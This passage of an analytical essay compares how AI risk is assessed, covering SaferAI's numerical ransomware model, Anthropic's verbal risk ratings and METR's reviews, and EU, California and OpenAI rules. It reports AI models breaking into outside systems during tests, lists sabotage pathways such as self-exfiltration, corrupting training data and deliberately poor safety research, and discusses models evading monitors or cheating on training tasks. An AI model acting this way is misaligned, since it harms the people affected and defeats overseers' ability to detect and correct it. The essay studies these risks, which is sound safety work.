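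This search is broader than SaferAI's, which begins with known types of attacker. Murray and colleagues say it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It also cannot guarantee a complete list, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving a margin for unforeseen risks.

Assessors then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, which can each span a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities make little sense for events with no history. They ask assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

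Bands show the uncertainty in an estimate, but that uncertainty grows quickly when several bands are combined. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the framework estimates a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If each lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The multiplication is still valid, unlike that behind the risk priority number, because each band is a range of probabilities.

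The choice between bands and point values matters less than it seems. SaferAI's range for the ransomware gang, from $9 million to $1.7 billion, would span more than two tenfold bands. Quoting only the middle figure of $103 million gives a false impression of precision, but the researchers published the full range. Their approach keeps more information than a band does, such as which end of the range is more likely. Bands are quicker to produce and hard to mistake for measurements.

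### Can anyone check the numbers?

The modellers' main reply to their critics is that an explicit guess can be corrected. Two assessors who disagree about whether AI "significantly" increases attacks may never find out why, but if one estimates 12 ransomware gangs and the other estimates 40, they can compare their reasons. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that other experts could find exactly where they disagree.

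This reply is somewhat persuasive. The researchers wrote down every step, so a reader needs only minutes to find and correct an error like the mismatch between the assumed success rate of 10% and the calculated 6.4%.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert and wrote false reasons for those three. He objected to all of them. But the test covered only one person and three numbers. It shows only that he could spot deliberate changes, and he would still miss an error that most experts share.

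Checking the final estimates against events is harder. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't appear, the model needs review. They expect that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, each gang will carry out so many more attacks of this kind that security companies should notice.

Ransomware losses, however, also change a great deal for reasons other than AI. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025, and the average cost of recovery nearly halved too. Police action can shut down a leading operation within weeks. Such changes would make it hard to show that AI had caused even a doubling of the damage. Linking that increase to one level of AI skill would be harder still, because AI models improve while the losses are changing.

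The researchers would rather predict the results of controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Publishing the predictions in advance would prevent anyone from adjusting them later. Such trials could test the probability of breaking into a network or gaining administrator rights, and would probably be the best evidence available on those steps. The trials could not show how many new gangs would form or how often they would attack, which were the inputs the experts disagreed about most.

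## Anthropic's risk reports: listed pathways with ratings in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In each report it lists pathways to disaster, as in a failure listing, and then judges how large the risk is, as in a probability estimate. It gives this judgement in words such as "very low" rather than numbers. Words avoid the false precision of a figure like SaferAI's $103 million, but they are harder to combine, compare and check.

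### From the pilot to August 2026

Anthropic began with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, finished in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Sabotage here means actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company claimed that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. It didn't think these three claims were enough, so it also assessed nine pathways. For each, it recorded how much reassurance came from the model's limited skills and its goals, the company's ability to detect trouble, and anything specific to the pathway. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

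In the pilot, Anthropic also explains that it gave no number because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. That is a fair reason, but a rating in words can hide disagreement, because people who can't agree on whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 may still agree to call it "very low".

No decision depended on the pilot, because Opus 4 was below the capability threshold that would have required such a report. In February 2026 the reports became part of the company's safety policy, with a new one due every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, rated four kinds of catastrophe:

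| Kind of catastrophe | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage rating has since risen. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised the rating to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The April wording could mean that the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold, whereas a numerical estimate would have committed the company to a specific increase.

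The February list also has eight pathways, omitting one from the pilot in which a model leaks secrets to damage its developer. In the pilot, the company was less able to rule out this pathway than any other, though it was also the furthest removed from a catastrophe. Dropping it is reasonable in a report about catastrophes, but it shows that the length of the list depends partly on how severe a failure must be for the company to include it.

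The February report's definition of sabotage included harm that a model did "inadvertently". The August report excludes honest mistakes, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this leaves out too much. He points to the Hugging Face incident, in which he considers most of the harm a by-product of models pursuing other goals. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case had found a similar gap.

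### How the August report divides the risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most elaborate so far. Its section on misalignment mainly covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which the company uses internally and does not plan to release. The eight pathways are:

1. The model does safety research badly on purpose, across the board.
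2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants flaws in code that would help later misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. It runs inside the company without authorisation.
7. It undermines research at other leading AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The company defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work. It splits this into three parts:

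total = harm through the listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI has deliberately put into the model. The other two parts cover misalignment that arises by itself in training.

The company then divides the harm through listed pathways by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment is either "pervasive", appearing across so many situations that tests should reveal it, or "context-dependent", appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The expected harm from each type is a product:

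expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Most of the factors then get a rating in words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
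| Unknown, context-dependent | One rating covers this and the next column | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, meaning they are true whatever the numbers are. This is their main strength, because any catastrophe caused by a misaligned model has to fall under one of the terms, and a reader can see which claim is supposed to deal with it. But Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could measure the quantities.

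The table also shows how much the argument depends on Anthropic not having missed anything. The company relies on pervasive misalignment being very unlikely to exist, and much of the evidence for that is that nobody has seen it. It is only mildly confident that safeguards would contain such misalignment, and it does not argue that the misalignment would be harmless.

The first of the report's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would let a model undermine the oversight meant to reveal misalignment. This is an inability argument, much narrower than the pilot's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

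### What the words mean

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials who approved the wording, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Organisations have since tried to define such words, but their definitions differ. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 5% to 20% to American intelligence agencies. Publishing a definition also doesn't fully prevent misinterpretation. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports, the answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when participants could look up the definitions. The answers were closer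 to the intended meanings when the sentences themselves included the numbers.

People also read the same word differently depending on the subject. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that a phrase such as "a slight chance" suggests a higher probability when the event is common. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI models from which to judge how common they are, so a reader who already fears one will probably take "low" to mean a higher probability than a reader who thinks the idea far-fetched.

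The pilot's phrase "not completely negligible" is even harder to interpret, because people disagree about which probabilities are negligible, and the same person might ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a suitcase but not the same chance of losing a city.

Aviation regulators also use words, but they define them by failure rates that suit the danger. For a large passenger aircraft, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. The climate and intelligence scales would be of little use for failures this rare, since their lowest categories start at around 1%. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million per year, is 100,000 times lower than 1%.

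Anthropic gave examples in February of what its ratings meant. It would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked that work closely. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, so the company had moved some way from the first example towards the second. The examples show which situation is riskier, but not by how much, so how far this shift raised the risk is a matter of opinion.

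Anthropic was more exact about severity than about likelihood. A footnote in the February report gives the example of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If the chance of catastrophe were otherwise 10%, such sabotage would raise it to at least 15%. Readers can't do a similar calculation with the likelihood of sabotage because it has no number.

### Multiplying and adding ratings

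The formulas call for multiplication and addition, and words allow neither. To see how much this matters, take unknown pervasive misalignment, and suppose that a model with it would cause a catastrophe one time in ten if nothing stopped it. Suppose also that "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means 60%, so safeguards fail 40% of the time. Two readers who both accept the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" could then get these results:

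- If "very unlikely" means 10%, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250.
- If it means 0.1%, the risk is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

Many people would call both results "very low", but a regulator would hardly treat them alike.

Verbal ratings are also hard to combine across a chain of steps. To support the claim that safeguards would likely prevent harm inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would likely make many attempts, that many of these would likely fall under monitoring, that staff would likely detect at least one, and that they would then likely prevent the harm. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a 41% chance (0.8⁴), which is less than even odds. For the chain to reach 70%, each step would need about 91%. Anthropic may well have that much confidence in each step, but readers can't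 determine this from the word "likely".

By contrast, the case against pervasive misalignment combines several weaker ratings into a stronger one. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these models, and "unlikely" given its pre-release assessment. It concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

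This reasoning can be sound. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, a reader who starts from even odds and treats the four bodies of evidence as independent arrives at about 2%. But the experience with earlier models and the assessment both depend on the company's ability to notice misalignment, so they are open to a common-cause failure. If there is a one in ten chance that a model can hide misalignment, making those two ratings worthless, the combined figure doubles to about 4%.

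Addition is simpler, because a total can't be smaller than any of its parts. The company rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the total at least "low", however small the other two parts are. But the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The two statements are consistent if "very low" refers only to the listed pathways, but then the more reassuring rating covers only one part of the risk.

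The rating words overlap even within one document. In its February report, Anthropic rated three of its four risks as some version of "very low", then described each risk as "low" in its summary. It also concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. If that test already allows for "low" risks, raising a rating from "very low" to "low" can't change the result.

### The claim that threat modeling is sufficient

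The company's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", implies that the second part of the total, harm through unlisted pathways, is small. It is the only one of the eight claims without a word of degree such as "unlikely" or "low", although it is probably the hardest to be sure of.

Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find, and that it has a strong case against each. The earlier reports had only a short section on "other pathways", so the company has at least now made a claim that people can challenge. According to Mowshowitz, the argument about irreversible harm covers only the pathways in which a model escapes or runs without authorisation, and Anthropic also uses this claim, the seventh, to justify ignoring the others.

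He accepts the eight pathways as a reasonable list of possible failures, but denies that ruling them out rules out all others. The company built its safeguards with these pathways in mind, so the safeguards' success against them is poor evidence that they would work against anything unexpected. He compares this to the basic rule in machine learning that developers should test a model on examples they held back from training.

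His comparison also suggests how much a better test could show. Suppose an outside team invented eight new pathways without telling the people who design the safeguards, and the safeguards stopped all eight. This would show, at 95% confidence, only that the safeguards would stop at least about 69% of such pathways. It would still be better evidence than the current list, and a company could repeat the test with every report.

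On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set in which staff later found a fourth incident, from January. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

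The incidents were far from catastrophic, and they don't clearly fit any of the eight pathways. They are more relevant to the safeguards. The August report lists isolated test environments among the company's protections, and much of its argument depends on staff noticing when a model misbehaves. Mowshowitz asks how confident the company can be that it would notice, given that it looked for these incidents only after similar trouble at OpenAI.

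### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic attributed the higher rating in August to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes both statements.

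This is consistent because the level of risk is different from confidence in the argument about it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the company's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,700. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 480, even though the argument hasn't changed. Mowshowitz agrees with the company on this point, and would choose "low" even if he accepted all of its main claims.

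The weakness is that the formulas leave out this doubt. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, for example that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. It then works out a rating as if none of these applied and adjusts the rating at the end. A reader can't tell how much doubt moved the rating by one step, or how much more would move it to "moderate".

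Senior people at Anthropic also disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The company had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents and discussions, and the published review describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". A range of numbers would have shown how large the disagreement was.

The same review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had entirely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The criticisms are useful, but the review provides little independent support, because if the claim about covert capabilities were wrong, a review by one of the models in question would be wrong in the same way.

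### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the reports since the pilot. Its sharpest criticism is that the February section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field.

Much of the evidence came from a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The section argued only that the model could not fully automate research. It did not address the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research without taking it over, which could also be dangerous.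 This is the completeness problem within a single entry, as with the fire in the Nimrod's hazard log.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. Some of METR's additional evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it could not have supported the release decision. The rating was probably right, but the published argument for it was not good enough at the time.

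Anthropic planned changes to the section in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes these changes into account but still does not find the conclusion adequately supported.

METR published its assessment of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums it up as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without checking its evidence. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

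METR had much more access when it studied automated research again that autumn. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By August, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up in its own research at less than a factor of two, and its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements because the models scored too well on them.

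Greater access did not make the conclusion easier for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's agreement makes the "low" rating more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but without the redacted evidence, other experts can't repeat the reasoning as they could with SaferAI's published inputs.

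### Eleven months without the biological-weapon filters

In February the company described its protections against biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests in real time, monitoring of past conversations, and manual vetting of anyone exempt from the filters. It rated the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible".

At the time, the filters did not cover the people Anthropic pays through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic uses the results in training. This gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many of the vendors' checks were too weak for the purpose.

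One setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the filters and the recording of conversations for review. A reader of the February list would have counted the filters and the monitoring as two layers of protection, but for these users the one setting disabled both. Because their conversations weren't being recorded, the failure produced no warning.

The company later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have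 increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but only if the search flagged the right conversations. A few months later, the company's first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed one of them.

Anthropic then corrected its earlier rating, which few organisations do. It now rates the risk in February as "low" instead of "very low", and explains that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had listed the right hazard and the right safeguards but had left out a place where the safeguards needed to work. The Nimrod safety case similarly relied on fire protection that the dry bay lacked.

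Finding the gap required listing every route by which people reached the models and checking whether the filters ran on each one. The company had paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters, but such tests measure how well the filters work where they are running, so more of them would not have revealed the gap. STPA, the method Mylius tried, might have prompted such a list, but only if someone had included the contractors in the diagram.

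A numerical estimate would probably have missed the gap as well. If tests had shown that the filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests, an analyst would have entered 5% as the share that got through. If a tenth of dangerous requests had come through the unfiltered route, the true share would have been 14.5%, nearly three times as high. But after learning of the gap, the analyst could have replaced the 5% and reported how much the total changed. When Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low", readers learned the direction of the error but not its size.

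The company also now thinks it more likely that other problems of this kind exist that it doesn't know about, according to The Next Web. Such discoveries are evidence about the line that Kaplan and Garrick labelled "other", and they can be counted. Between February and September 2026, a period of about eight months, the company reported four failures of safeguards: the missing filters, a separate case in which contractors gained unauthorised access to its models, and two batches of tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. At the same rate, the three to six months covered by each new report would bring about two or three more. None of the four led to a catastrophe, so they can't show how likely one is, but they are a reason to trust a safeguard less if nobody has checked it recently.

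## What laws and company policies ask developers to show

Anthropic can rate its risks in words because no law requires it to give numbers. The European Union and California both now have rules for frontier AI developers, and at least twelve companies have published safety policies. Most of these policies tie safeguards to what a model can do, and developers largely decide how to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

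### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, as the safety goals for American nuclear plants do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

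Most developers chose capability thresholds because they can check them by testing the model. To check a risk threshold, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how often the safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow. SaferAI's experts disagreed widely about some of these quantities even for ordinary ransomware.

A capability threshold also lets a company act before anyone has estimated the risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber skills. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security without first estimating how likely an attack was. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

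The drawback of capability thresholds is that the same capability can pose very different risks. A model that gives amateurs some help with a weapon is more dangerous with a hundred million users than with a hundred vetted ones, but it falls on the same side of the threshold in both cases.

### The 2024 proposal to derive one from the other

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, proposed using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately want to limit harm, but too hard to check reliably. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly.

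A made-up example shows how the middle step could work. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack. It expects 50 people a year to try and its safeguards to stop 90% of them, leaving five. Each of those five can then have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of success (0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002). The developer looks for the test score at which the model would give someone that chance, and sets the capability threshold there, or somewhat lower to leave a margin.

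If the safeguards stopped 99% of people instead, the limit for each remaining attacker would rise to 1 in 500, and the developer could allow a more skilled model. So the calculation sets requirements for both the model's skill and the safeguards. Every input is uncertain, probably most of all the link between a test score and an attacker's chance of success. But a critic who thinks 500 people would try can show how much stricter the threshold should be. If a company announces only a capability threshold, a critic can't tell how much risk the company was willing to accept.

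### How company policies score

Most companies have not clearly stated how much risk they would tolerate. METR proposed the idea of a company safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve examples. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure.

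Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors. Copying them would help much less with risk analysis, which includes setting a limit, because none of the twelve companies does risk analysis well.

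The companies did no better at listing all possible failures. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies started from fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The policies were therefore a weak basis for either kind of safety argument.

These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also promotes numerical risk models, and a scorer who thought such numbers meaningless would have given higher scores. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They want explicit limits because outsiders can then see when a company relaxes them, whether or not the numbers are accurate. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that several measured their own risk against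 their competitors'. Standards could therefore fall across the whole industry even if every company kept its commitments.

The concern applies to OpenAI, which was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as Astra approached the Critical level. The new rules may well be stricter, but without a stated limit on risk, it will be hard to tell whether a new threshold allows more risk than the old one.

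### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms). The act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as Kaplan and Garrick did. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to meet the act's requirements another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

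A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to search for others through a structured process, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.
2. Model how each risk could lead to harm, building on the scenarios and using methods that are at least "state of the art".
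3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, again with state-of-the-art methods.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, one by one and overall, and go ahead only if they are.

The first two steps amount to listing possible failures, and the third calls for a probability estimate. But the code accepts estimates in words. A developer may give a single rating such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's "very low" and SaferAI's distribution of yearly losses would both be acceptable formats.

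The developer also doesn't have to base its decision in the fourth step on any probability it estimates in the third. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers by the model's capabilities, and it may add risk estimates to those definitions. It then explains why a model in a given tier, with its safeguards, is acceptable.

The developer must also leave an "appropriate" safety margin for problems such as tests that missed some of the model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It also doesn't specify how to judge the overall risk, which is difficult when the ratings of the separate risks can't be added up.

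Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define "state of the art" and that experts do not agree on what it is. Their workshop with 22 specialists produced a long list of unanswered questions, including how to validate a risk model and who should build it. Some researchers propose working from scenarios, and others propose Bayesian networks that help set thresholds. For now, a developer can defend almost any careful method as state of the art. One advantage of the vague wording is that the requirement can tighten without anyone rewriting it. If regulators and researchers came to accept a particular way of estimating cyber risk, a developer using a cruder one would find it harder to call its method state of the art.

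### How OpenAI answers the code

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet both the European code and California's law. The company reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the document contains no such estimates and no limits to compare them with. Instead, it describes three tiers of capability for each risk. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing obstacles to larger operations.

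OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, and it sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached one. The decision about whether the model has reached it is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company builds in a margin by treating a test result as the least that a model can do, and by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. This is sensible, because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is weak. But the margin protects only against underestimating the model's skill, not against underestimating the number of attackers or overestimating the safeguards.

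The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Such a record would have been useful at Davis-Besse, where nobody wrote down why the regulator had changed its mind.

Two parts of the framework fit the code badly. The code requires tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation, but the framework has none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The top cyber tier closely matches the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra has already reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier. If a developer adds a tier every time a model reaches the top one, it needs some reason other than the model's position on the scale to think the risk is still acceptable.

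These documents set different numerical thresholds for severity. The governance framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI explains that the two documents serve different purposes. Neither gives the probability at which such an event would become unacceptable.

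### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and checks thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and it sets no level of risk above which a developer may not release a model.

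According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state chose this approach because AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be wrong. It lets companies design their own methods and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Because developers must also report serious incidents, the approach could produce the records that risk estimates now lack.

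A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to make vague commitments. A prosecutor could use a company's own estimates as evidence that it broke a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 per year, but would find it much harder to show that it broke a promise only to keep the risk "acceptable".

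### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The European code and SB 53 mostly concern models that are ready for release or use. OpenAI went further in its September 2026 guidelines, arguing that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The company calls the guidelines initial and expects to revise them.

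卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report in Chinese, summarises what the document should cover. The training team has to address three kinds of protection:

- Training that doesn't reward bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment. The team secures the isolated environments where the model works, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what the model did.
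- Monitoring. Automated monitors look for known types of misbehaviour, and training pauses by itself if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent. The training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If new information, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

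This is mainly a failure listing. The team names what could go wrong in training and describes the protection against it. In 卜's account, the team doesn't have to give a probability or meet a numerical limit, although a dissenter could include an estimate in the independent assessment. The monitors are built for known types of misbehaviour, so a new type would have to be caught by containment or by chance.

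The written dissent addresses Leveson's complaint that people who set out to prove a system safe will overlook evidence against it. Someone now has the job of finding that evidence, and the people writing the safety case can't ignore the result. The vetoes partly make up for the missing limit. If one reviewer would privately accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, another 1 in 1,000 and a third 1 in 10,000, the strictest standard applies. But outsiders don't learn what that standard was, and replacing the strictest reviewer changes it.

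Under the pause rule, a safety case is either valid or invalid. With a probability estimate, the team could recalculate after finding a flaw and carry on if the risk was still below the limit. That would save time when the flaw was minor, but it would also let people under pressure play down serious flaws. For a new kind of system, where risk estimates are mostly judgement, pausing first is probably better.

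All of this depends on staff who feel able to object, because an employee's written dissent is worth less if they fear for their job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that its handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. The Associated Press reported the company's position in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which was that the three had broken policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

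### Outside auditors and the missing limit

American developers have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist, with little to check a company against except its own policy.

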